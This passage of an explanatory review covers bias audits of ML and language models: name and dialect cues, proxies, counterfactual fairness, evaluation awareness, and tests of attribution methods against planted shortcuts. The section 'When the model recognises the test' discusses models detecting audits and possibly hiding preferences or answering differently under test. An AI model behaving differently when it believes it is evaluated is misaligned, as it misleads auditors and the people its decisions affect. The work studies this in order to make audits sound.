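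These figures may even overstate the agreement. Both changes are measured from the same answer, the one given without a cue, so any chance error in that answer affects both and raises the correlation.

The correlation was about 0.98 between different groups with the same kind of cue, but only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same group. Most of the change therefore came from adding a particular kind of text, whichever group it suggested. The triage audit showed the same thing when adding the word "English" changed a fifth of the ratings.

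Differences between groups were much less stable. Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users, separately for each cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue favoured Black users and another favoured White users, with 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap. The same happened for gender, also in eight of the nine. Names and earlier conversations tended to give ratios close to 1, so some of these differences were small, and a study this large can detect a reversal that hardly matters in practice.

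They also estimate that an auditor using only one cue would get the direction of the racial difference wrong in 32.4% of cases, where "wrong" means different from the direction that most of the cues gave. The majority may not be right, so the figure is better read as how often cues disagree.

### Does the model notice the group?

One reason for the disagreement is that some cues barely signal race to the models. Tonneau and colleagues gave the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

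| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| First name | 4.7% to 11.2% | 8.6% to 35.6% | almost never |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

A null result with names can therefore mean either that the model treats Black and White users alike or that it did not connect the names with race. In the pain audit, the six cases that Young and Matthews wrote used full names, and surnames such as Hernandez make the connection easier. But the 50 cases written by clinicians used only first names. The audit's results with names are evidence about race only for models that made the connection.

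Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that asking the model is an imperfect check. A model trained to avoid guessing people's race might answer "unknown" while still reacting to the name. Without a cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", while the other two models classified nearly every user as White.

OLMo2-7B never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet it had the largest differences between the dialect and standard English of any model, with ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. It may have been responding to the form of the sentences without treating them as a sign of race. The dialect versions were also easier to read, according to a standard formula based on sentence and word length, while earlier conversations made the prompts harder to read. Readability predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and task, and the race that the model inferred predicted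 them in seven.

Whatever its cause, the effect of dialect can still do harm. The ratio of 0.92 means that prompts in African American English got worse outcomes on average in one of the three tasks. But the remedy depends on the cause, because removing the model's internal representation of race would do little if the model is reacting to grammar.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues, checking beforehand how strongly each one signals the group and what else it changes, and reporting the result for each separately. There is a trade-off between realism and control. Writing a request in a dialect is realistic but changes the whole request, while an explicit label changes little besides the stated group but is less realistic, since few people begin a question about their salary by giving their race.

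### When the attribute is not in the input

All these audits change something that signals the person's group. They leave the rest of the description alone, including any features that differ between groups. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants like this, with income and a postcode index both on a scale from 0 to 1:

score = 0.5·income + 0.5·postcode index

Groups A and B have the same average income, but on average group A lives in postcodes with a higher index.

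| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average income | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Average postcode index | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average score | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Average score after switching the stated race | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The formula doesn't include race, so changing an applicant's race doesn't change their score. Yet group B scores 0.2 lower on average. If the bank lends to people who score above 0.6, the average applicant from group A gets a loan and the average applicant from group B doesn't. The postcode is a proxy for race, whether or not the bank intended it.

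A perturbation test can show that the score depends on the postcode, because raising the index from 0.4 to 0.8 raises anyone's score by 0.2. But the test can't show that this effect is related to race. For that, the tester needs to know how the index differs between the groups. With a linear score like this one, the gap between the groups' average scores is the sum of each feature's weight times the difference between its group averages: 0.5·0 + 0.5·0.4 = 0.2.

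Leaving out a protected attribute, sometimes called "fairness through blindness", does not guarantee equal results. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) notes that even reasonable-looking features, such as a student's study time or a patient's earlier health care, can depend on a protected attribute.

Bertrand and Mullainathan deliberately excluded this route from the résumé experiment by assigning addresses at random, so both groups had equally good ones. They also found that employers preferred applicants from wealthier neighbourhoods. If real African-American applicants more often live in poorer neighbourhoods, their addresses put them at a disadvantage in addition to their names, but the 3.2 points measure only the effect of the name.

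The triage audit has a similar gap. The further-trained Qwen model learned from nurses' urgency ratings. If nurses rated some groups' symptoms as less urgent, the model could have learned to do the same from how the notes describe those patients. Adding a line about race to a finished note wouldn't reveal that.

A gap like the bank's does not by itself show unfairness. In home insurance, for example, a postcode may reflect flood risk. The demographic parity rule requires scores to have the same distribution in every group regardless of such reasons, so it would reject the bank's formula.

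### Changing what follows from the attribute

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, propose a requirement for individuals that also covers proxies. Roughly, a prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group, with everything that follows from group membership changed as well. In symbols:

P(f_{G←g}(U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(f_{G←g′}(U) = y | X = x, G = g)

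G is the group, which is g for this person and g′ in the comparison. X is the rest of the person's record, and U stands for background facts that aren't in the record but help determine it. The arrow means that we set the group to that value and let its effects follow.

In the bank example, suppose that belonging to group A raises a person's postcode index by 0.4 and has no other effect. An applicant from group B has an index of 0.3. The tester works out the part of the index that doesn't depend on the group, here 0.3, then switches the group and adds the 0.4. The index becomes 0.7 and the score rises by 0.2, so the formula fails the test. Switching only the stated race would have left the index at 0.3, and the formula would have passed.

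The bank could pass by subtracting 0.4 from the index of everyone in group A before calculating the score. Both groups would then score 0.5 on average, so the bank would also meet the requirement of equal average scores. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* argues that the two approaches are much more alike than they seem.

It is hard to know what else would change if the attribute changed. Suppose that most of group B live in a region where everyone's index is low, and that they would live there even if they belonged to group A. The bank's records could look the same, but switching the group would no longer change the index. The original formula would then pass, even though the gap of 0.2 would remain.

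Even if the tester knows that group membership affects the index, the group averages don't show what would have happened to a particular person. Suppose indices are spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.6 in group B and from 0.6 to 1.0 in group A. Switching to group A might add 0.4 for everyone, so that 0.3 becomes 0.7, or it might reverse the order, so that the lowest becomes the highest and 0.3 becomes 0.9. The second is far-fetched, but both fit the records perfectly. If the score were corrected for the first, it would still change by 0.1 for this person under the second.

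Kusner and colleagues illustrate their method by predicting law students' first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and an entrance exam score. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) describes one approach, which assumes that race, sex and hidden variables together determine the grades and exam scores. The prediction then uses only the hidden variables, which might include a student's knowledge. The result is only as good as the assumptions about how race and sex affect the recorded scores. For a language model that reads free text, the tester would need assumptions about how race and sex affect everything a person might write.

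### Can race be switched on its own?

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a deeper objection in 2020. A causal model treats sex or race as a separate variable, which the tester can change while the rest of the model keeps working as before. They argue that sex can't be separated this way, because many of its supposed effects, such as how a person is treated or which jobs they end up in, are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. Without these effects, the variable would no longer represent sex as people know it, and it would be unclear what the model's counterfactual person was supposed to be.

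When a square covers the snout in the dog photograph, the animal is still clearly a dog, and everyone agrees on what the tester changed. It is much less clear what an applicant would be like if they were of another race but had the same family history, schools and neighbourhood. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that before anyone can say whether a decision is counterfactually fair, someone has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and decide what makes one close to the real world.

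A correspondence audit avoids this objection because it changes a name on a page, not anyone's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan say that they assigned names and not race, and that their results may not represent African-Americans with less distinctive names. A résumé gives an employer or a language model only signals of race, such as a name. The question of what the model does when "Emily" becomes "Lakisha" has a definite answer, whatever race is. Based on their results, Tonneau and colleagues similarly think that apparent effects of race or gender are better understood as responses to specific signals.

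This answer works for the claim that a signal changed the output. It doesn't help with counterfactual fairness, which requires saying what would happen if the person's race were different. It also leaves open when a response to a signal counts as racial discrimination. Suppose employers reject Lakisha because her name makes them think of a poor family. Bertrand and Mullainathan treat this as a rival explanation and try to rule it out. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, the assumed link with poverty may be part of what race means to those employers, so a measurement that excluded it would leave out some of the discrimination. A tester can't settle this disagreement by finding better-matched names, because it is about what the names should be matched on.

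An audit of signals also can't measure by itself how much a group loses overall, because that depends on how many of its members send the signal. If writing in a dialect lowers the chance of a loan by 8 percentage points and a quarter of a group's applicants write in it, the group's approval rate falls by 2 points. The audit can measure the 8-point effect, but finding the share of applicants who write in the dialect requires data on real applicants.

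## When the model recognises the test

The employers who received Bertrand and Mullainathan's invented résumés had no reason to suspect an experiment. A prompt that shows a language model the same résumé four times under four names looks much more like an experiment. If a model responds differently to such prompts than to ordinary ones, an audit measures its sensitivity to names under test conditions, which may be a poor guide to how much it relies on them in ordinary use.

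An audit can still measure a bias correctly when the model recognises the test and changes its answers. Suppose a model ordinarily rates an application 4.0 under the name Emily and 3.7 under the name Lakisha. If both versions look equally like a test and the model rates each 0.5 higher as a result, the ratings become 4.5 and 4.2, and the audit still finds the correct gap of 0.3. But if the model rates both versions 4.2, the audit misses the gap. The tester therefore needs to know whether the look of the prompt changes the gap, which is harder to find out than whether it changes the ratings.

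### Identifying a test and responding to it

A model that can identify a test may still answer as it otherwise would, just as someone who knows they are taking a driving test may drive as usual.

There is reasonable evidence that models can identify tests. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models whether transcripts came from tests or ordinary use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the AUC as about 0.83 for the best models and 0.92 for people. However, a model that can make this distinction when asked may not make it while rating job applicants.

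Some researchers therefore look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. They train a probe to separate test questions from ordinary chats, but the two usually differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova trained one on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then rewrote ordinary user messages as benchmark questions, for example with four answer options. The probe classified 94.5% of these messages as tests but none of the test items written as casual conversation, so it had learned to detect the format.

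A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and format, misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten messages and correctly classified all the conversational test items. Devbunova concludes that the probe had learned the difference in purpose. But the conversational test items all came from one dataset, and a single language model had written all the rewrites, so it may instead have learned to recognise where the text came from.

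*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports a related weakness. Two internal directions built from different wordings of the same concept agreed far less than two built from the same wording with different examples. A probe's reading is therefore weak evidence that a model has recognised a test, and even weaker evidence of whether recognition affected its answer.

Researchers have also deliberately trained a model to behave differently when its input looks like a test.

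### Making the purpose visible

Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, changed how much a prompt looked like a test of gender bias and measured how the answers changed. They described a person by a physical attribute, such as a moustache or long hair, and recorded the probabilities that six models gave to "he", "she" and "they". The prompts varied in whether they mentioned gender and in whether they contained an explicit instruction or were just the start of a text. For instance, one version asked for the word that comes to mind on hearing the attribute, and another asked for the "gendered pronoun".

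To compare two versions of a prompt, Gao and Kreiss add up the absolute changes in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" and halve the total. If the shares go from 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 0.3, the share that moved. For most of the models, the average was about 0.5. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than adding an instruction, and the shares generally shifted from "he" towards "they".

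We should expect some of this shift, because asking for a gendered pronoun differs from asking for a word. The multiple-choice task has another problem, because its published templates list "She" as an option in the version that doesn't mention gender, but "They" in the version that does. If Gao and Kreiss ran the templates as published, the models could choose "they" only in the version that mentions gender.

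Gao and Kreiss made a cleaner comparison using an existing bias benchmark whose questions already mention gender, for example by asking whether women or men prefer a certain subject. They put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and changed nothing else. On one set of questions, the bias score of Flan-T5-xxl, the largest model they tried, fell from 0.80 to 0.19. Across four sizes of Flan-T5 and two sets of questions, all eight scores moved closer to zero.

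The answers also became less varied in all eight cases. A model that answered "women" to every question wouldn't be matching subjects to stereotypes, so part of the fall may come from models repeating the same answer.

This experiment shows that announcing a bias test can change a model's answers, but it doesn't show that models recognise unannounced tests. Gao and Kreiss decline to infer awareness from their results. Texts about gender bias probably use pronouns differently from other texts, and a model that had learned this from its training data would change its answers in the same way without representing the prompt as a test. Either way, a score from an announced test is a poor guide to the model's answers without the announcement.

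### Hiding the attribute among others

Social scientists have long tried to hide the purpose of their questions from respondents. In a factorial survey, they describe an imaginary person with several attributes, vary all of them at random and ask for a single judgement. A respondent who sees an applicant's job, hobby, family and gender together is less likely to realise that the survey is about gender.

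Weeber, Hinz and colleagues gave four such surveys to people and to 11 language models (*Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, 2026). In one, respondents imagined being a landlord and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. On average, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who weren't trans. The six models trained to follow instructions rated trans women the same or up to 0.15 points higher. Yet on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias, the models tended to choose the stereotypical answer when the text didn't settle the question.

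Weeber and colleagues suggest that words such as "trans" trigger socially desirable answers that the models learned late in training. Their results give this hypothesis mixed support. They compared versions of five models from before and after that stage of training, and the difference in favour of trans women rose in three models and fell in two. Still, mixing an explicit label with other details did not make these models answer as people did.

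### Aid appeals with the comparison disguised

*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) signalled race and gender only through names and disguised the comparison between them. The benchmark contains 600 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education. Lukk wrote them by hand, basing their length and content on 1.3 million real crowdfunding campaigns. Fourteen models rated the appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked them in groups and divided $10,000 among the claimants in each group.

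When the models rated appeals one at a time, they slightly favoured minority claimants, scoring Black claimants 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, the direction clearly reversed only for Asian claimants, who came 0.067 positions behind White claimants. Hispanic claimants came 0.044 positions behind, but the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. Black claimants did about as well as White claimants.

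Each group was either transparent, with claimants who told the same story and differed only in their names, or disguised, with a different story for each claimant. Lukk paired every race equally often with every story and every place in the list, so the effects of the stories should cancel out over the whole set, even though no single disguised prompt contains a matched comparison.

The typical model divided the money equally in every transparent group that varied race, but in only 2% of the disguised ones. The average gap between White and other claimants was $36 in the transparent groups and $121 in the disguised ones. For gender, the gap rose from $25 to $102. An equal share for four claimants is $2,500, so the larger racial gap is only about 5% of a share.

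These averages ignore which side each model favoured, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. Even a model with no racial preference would produce some gap in the disguised groups, depending on which names were paired with which stories. If these pairings made the amounts vary with a standard deviation of $500, two races would differ by about $51 on average across 120 groups through chance alone. Chance adds nothing in a transparent group that the model splits equally. Lukk could have measured the chance gap with placebo groups, in which the stories differ but all the names come from the same race and gender, but the benchmark doesn't include any. Part of the increase from $36 to $121 may be noise.

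Lukk thinks the equal splits probably come from models detecting an audit, but offers two other explanations. The prompts may resemble bias tests in the training data, or the models may be right to give equal shares to people with identical needs. Lukk's objection to the last explanation is that the same models treat groups unequally once the comparison is disguised. This objection depends on how strong the evidence is that those gaps between groups aren't noise.

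Lukk also points out that the typical model split the money equally in only 3% of transparent groups that varied the *cause* of the need, such as a redundancy or a drinking problem. But the cause might be a reason to give one person more. A better control would vary something that shouldn't matter and that nobody associates with discrimination.

### Hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran included both such a control and the placebo groups in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They tested whether Lukk's reversal between ratings and rankings also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models that Lukk hadn't tested: Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, whose weights are public, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In each domain, they combined 12 profiles with each of the 40 names from Lukk's study. The models rated each application from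 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it and ranked applications in groups of four.

Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, across three domains and three formats. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

There may still be a small difference in the ratings. Black applicants scored 0.047 points higher than White applicants in hiring and 0.045 higher in lending, about half the advantage Lukk found, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The lending result has a p-value of roughly 0.0025, but the strongest of the 36 results would need one below about 0.0014 to remain significant on its own after the correction. In triage the difference was only 0.003.

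The rankings showed no penalty, but the planned sample was too small to rule out one as small as Lukk's. After seeing this, Vohra and Ravikiran had the models rank another 600 disguised groups of job applicants. Over all 750 groups, Black and White applicants differed by 0.008 positions, and the data excluded a penalty for Black applicants larger than 0.052. They compare this limit with the 0.067-position penalty for Asian claimants in Lukk's rankings. But Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants, so the extra data don't directly test the penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants. In lending and triage, the smallest differences that the rankings could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, both larger than Lukk's.

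When the five models judged Lukk's original appeals, they placed Asian claimants 0.064 positions behind in the rankings and Black claimants 0.193 points ahead in the ratings. These differences are in the same directions as before, but both intervals include zero, so the results neither confirm nor contradict Lukk's findings.

Two differences in design may also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, whereas Lukk asked for a strict order. They also disguised the comparison by giving the four candidates profiles of different quality. If one candidate is clearly the strongest, a name is unlikely to change the order. Lukk's stories were meant to be roughly interchangeable, so a small preference could more easily affect the order.

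### What a tie shows

Vohra and Ravikiran built 150 groups of each of four kinds in every domain. For each wording of the question, the table gives the share of groups that the models tied and the share that they later described as a test of fairness or bias.

| Group of four candidates | Tied | "Fairness test", chosen from a list | "Fairness test", in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names of four races | 100% | 100% | 89% |
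| Same profile, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, names of four races (disguised) | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, names from one race and gender (placebo) | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models also tied every group whose members differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, where they had no racial preference to hide. The prompt allowed equal ranks for applications of equal priority, which includes applications that are the same in every relevant respect. If Vohra and Ravikiran had tested only the first kind of group, it might have seemed that the models preferred some races but gave equal ranks to hide it because the test was obvious.

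The ties don't show that the models lack a preference either. An employer who would choose Emily over Lakisha in a close contest might still rank them equally when their résumés are identical and ties are allowed. The hobby groups also don't rule out an effect of recognition, because the models described them as bias tests just as often. Every group with matching profiles also looked like a test, so the experiment can't separate the effect of matching profiles from the effect of recognition.

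Lukk's equal splits can be interpreted the same way. Lukk didn't allow ties in the rankings, but models still broke the required format to give them in 6.8% of the transparent groups that varied race, compared with 0.06% of the disguised ones.

### A question that suggested its own answer

To measure whether models recognised the test, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model one of its earlier requests in a new session and asked what the request was for. The model had to choose from five answers: routine processing of applications, a test of decision quality, a test of fairness or demographic bias, generation of synthetic data, or "cannot determine".

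The models chose "fairness" for 70% of the disguised groups and 74% of the placebo groups. In the placebo groups, all four candidates had names from the same race and gender, so there was no demographic comparison to recognise. The 70% figure therefore does not show that the disguise mostly failed. The rates also varied widely between models. Qwen3.5 chose "fairness" for 33% of the disguised groups, while Gemini and Kimi chose it for all of them.

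When the models described the purpose in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised groups. The list had evidently suggested an answer that they rarely gave unprompted. Vohra and Ravikiran sorted the open answers with a keyword rule and had no independent check of its accuracy. They treat 2% as a lower bound on recognition and 70% as an upper bound, so the recognition rate remains very uncertain. Both versions ask about the request afterwards, so neither can show what influenced the ranking.

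### How small a disparity the audit could find

Vohra and Ravikiran also added disparities of known size to the triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted sizes fairly well, so the analysis could detect disparities. But the intervals for the two smallest include zero, and the disputed effects are about that small. The check also covers only triage rankings, and it tests the statistical analysis rather than the models. A model that concealed a preference during the audit would still produce a null result, however well the analysis recovered planted disparities.

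### The order of the list and the choice of applications

A candidate's place in the list had at least as much effect as any name. Candidates listed first ranked 0.11 positions higher (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. The interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero, so list order may not matter more.

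Because every race appeared equally often in every position, this effect didn't distort the racial comparisons. If an auditor always listed the White candidate first, the effect would look like a preference for White candidates. Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem, and *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) cites evidence that reordering the options can greatly change a model's accuracy.

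Vohra and Ravikiran came close to reporting a false effect themselves. When they reworded the instructions for rating job applicants, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones. But this smaller experiment had paired the Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications had averaged 2.96, against 3.39 for the ones with White names. When they compared the names on the same applications, the effect of the new wording shrank to −0.01. They could easily have explained the false result by saying that the model had recognised one wording as a test and not the other.

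### What the three studies support together

Strong evidence shows that the form of an audit can change its result. Gao and Kreiss changed bias scores by adding three words, and both Lukk and Vohra and Ravikiran found that models treated candidates equally when only their names differed. A null result from a transparent side-by-side comparison therefore provides very little evidence of how a model treats applicants who differ in the usual ways.

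The evidence that disguising the comparison reveals a hidden bias is much weaker. Lukk's larger gaps may be partly noise, and Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised groups showed no reliable difference. Their null result is also limited because they used short prompts and only names as cues. Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, found differences in hiring decisions after they added realistic details to simple prompts.

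None of the three studies shows that a model identified a test and changed its answers for that reason. If recognition reduces bias, the models that most often identify tests should show the smallest gaps. Of the five models Vohra and Ravikiran tested, Gemini chose "fairness test" most often for single applications (96%) and had the smallest rating gap in hiring. But it was also the only model that reasoned before rating, because its provider doesn't let users turn reasoning off. The other four show no clear pattern.

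Reasoning may narrow a rating gap even when models don't recognise more requests as fairness tests. When Vohra and Ravikiran turned on reasoning for two of the other models, the combined rating gap fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points, while the share of requests that the models identified as fairness tests barely changed, from 64% to 62%. This was a small exploratory experiment.

A direct test would keep the applications the same and change only the signs of a test. The tester could show a model the same disguised group with and without a line labelling the applications as invented, and repeat this with placebo groups. If the racial gap were 0.30 without the line and 0.05 with it, while the gaps in the placebo groups stayed the same, the line would have reduced the gap by 0.25. Unlike "Gender Bias Test:", this line doesn't indicate what kind of answer the tester wants.

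## Checking the test against known answers

Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities in their triage rankings to check their statistical analysis. To check the whole procedure, a tester can train a model that has to use a particular feature, then see whether the perturbation test shows that it does. The tester must also run the test on models that don't use the feature, since a test that flagged every model would never miss one that does. The test's hit rate is how often it flags models that use the feature, and its false-alarm rate is how often it flags models that don't.

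### Forcing a model to use a feature

Putting a watermark on every X-ray that shows cancer doesn't guarantee that a classifier will use the watermark, because it could learn to recognise tumours instead. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that earlier experimenters had overlooked this possibility. They had used photographs of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal, and assumed that a correct map would mark only the background. But a model trained on the same photographs could classify them accurately from either the animal or the background alone.

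To avoid the problem, Zhou and colleagues keep each label with probability r and otherwise switch it to the other class. If r is 0.5, the new labels are random, so nothing in the original photographs predicts them. They then alter the photographs to match the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every photograph with a positive label. A classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of 50%, so one that reaches 95% must be using it.

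In one experiment, researchers trained 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species. Each network's photographs had one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the researchers measured how much of each map's total attribution fell within the area that the alteration could affect. A correct map would score close to 100%, and a random map would score about the area's share of the image. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the area covered 40% of the image. No method consistently came close to 100%.

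The maps often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network probably responds to the watermark and predicts the negative class when there is none. LIME and the sliding grey square can hide a watermark but can't add one, so their maps of an unmarked photograph can't show that the network relies on watermarks.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem with text. In beer reviews with random labels, they changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" if the label was positive and to "a" if it was negative. The network reached 97% accuracy, but these words received only 8.6% of the total attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the text. Deleting one word at a time would probably fail too, because most reviews contain several articles and the remaining ones would still reveal the label.

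Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before any real analysis by training models that must use certain known features and checking whether the planned method finds them.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

A tester who already suspects that a model relies on a watermark doesn't need an attribution map, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it is enough to compare the model's outputs with and without the watermark. Shortcuts that the tester hasn't thought of are harder to detect. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studies this case.

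In one study, researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a network had learned this shortcut, they added the same signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the signal if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the class trained with it, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class. The researchers therefore used a perturbation test of a suspected feature to establish their known answers.

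Then they compared each attribution map with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. All four methods use gradients instead of hiding patches. The table gives the similarity for tagged images.

| Method | Bone age: network uses the tag | Bone age: network ignores it | Dog breeds: network uses the tag | Dog breeds: network ignores it |
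|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On dog breeds, the gradient method's similarity of 0.71 is not evidence of success, because the network that ignored the tag scored 0.76. *Feature salience* (2026) reports the same kind of false alarm in all five methods it tested, whose maps highlighted a watermark even when the model had trained on images without watermarks. Some of the maps had much in common with the output of a simple edge filter, which doesn't use the model at all.

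A tester who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of such images from networks that relied on the tag with maps from normal networks, and concluded that the maps would not alert anyone. For bone age, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But a tester with only one network has no normal map for comparison, and a map of an untagged image can't highlight a tag.

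They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants knew that it might use a shortcut. Those who didn't know gave a classifier with a shortcut a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so the explanations made them warier, but not enough to reject it. Even among those who knew, only the users of TCAV, which measures a model's dependence on concepts chosen by the tester, gave a median rating below 3. Ribeiro and colleagues' students did better with the huskies, but the snow was visible in the photographs.

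*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

### Reliance by degrees

Real models may rely only slightly on a shortcut, so a useful test should also distinguish weak reliance from strong. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) varied this reliance by adding a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set. As the share rose, the network made more mistakes on dogs without the patch and on ships with it.

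*Hide and Seek* (2026) used a similar design to check a method that hides whole concepts. As a classifier relies more on a planted shortcut, it should rely less on the real concepts, and its accuracy without the shortcut should fall. Across four shortcut rates, the size of the method's scores for real concepts correlated with that accuracy at 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other. None of the three variants of a rival method was reliable on both datasets. A high correlation shows that the scores move in the right direction, but not that they are the right size. If the scores fell only from 0.9 to 0.8 while the classifier stopped relying on the real concepts altogether, the correlation could still be almost perfect.

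*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) counted hits and false alarms for classifiers that receive both an image and a text. In one dataset, planting a mark in the image raised the image's average share of the attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. The method flagged every case with a shortcut in the image and 73.8% of those with a shortcut in the text, and it raised no false alarms. But the experiment used at most 15 inputs per group. Even zero false alarms on 30 clean inputs would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10%.

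### An audit that its own researchers call inconclusive

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, planted shortcuts in five datasets by skewing the training data. In the chest X-rays, 90% of the training images showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. A ResNet-50 trained on these images was 41 percentage points more accurate on its best combination of sex and diagnosis than on its worst. When trained on balanced data, the gap was 12 points.

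They used two more models to estimate which regions of each image were linked to the shortcut and which to the task. One was trained on balanced data and the other to predict the shortcut attribute. They divided each image into 256 squares and masked the 32 with the highest shortcut scores, the 32 with the highest task scores, or 32 chosen at random.

Masking the shortcut regions should narrow the accuracy gap if the model gets the shortcut from them. It narrowed in only 5 of the 20 combinations of dataset, network and type of map. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, masking shortcut regions raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.3 points, while masking random regions lowered it by 8.7 points and masking task regions lowered it by 26.5. Its accuracy gap grew in all three cases.

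Achara and colleagues say the occlusion tests "are not conclusive", because masking can make the images unfamiliar and doesn't show how shortcut information spreads inside the model. When they used smaller squares, random masks sometimes did more damage than the targeted ones. The Waterbirds shortcut is also hard to hide, because it is the background, and masking an eighth of the picture leaves plenty of land or water in view. The results therefore give little reason to think the models had stopped using their shortcuts.

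The random masks were still worth including. On photographs of skin lesions, masking the task regions lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.5 points, but random masks lowered it by 3.6. Without that comparison, the 2.5-point drop might have looked like evidence that the model used the task regions.

### Scores that fit opposite answers

Some attribution methods can fail for a mathematical reason, however carefully the tester applies them. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output on the input minus its average output over the replacement values. It is linear, roughly, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's function when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature.

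The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, so that knowing a model's outputs near the input helps little in predicting its outputs elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The theorem also requires some of the replacement values to lie well away from the input.

An invented example with a single feature x shows the problem. The tester replaces x with values spread evenly from 0 to 1. The actual value is 0.5, and the tester wants to know whether a small increase would change the output. Completeness then fixes the score at f(0.5) minus the average of f. Suppose that three models all output 0.25 when x is below 0.4 or above 0.6, but behave differently in between:

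| Output between 0.4 and 0.6 | f(0.5) | Average output | Score | Effect of raising x to 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 − x | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.05 |

The score is the same whether the output rises, stays level or falls. Changing the 0.25 would change all three models' scores by the same amount without affecting their behavior near 0.5. In the worst case, then, no rule based only on the scores can have a hit rate above its false-alarm rate, so no such rule can do better than a coin toss.

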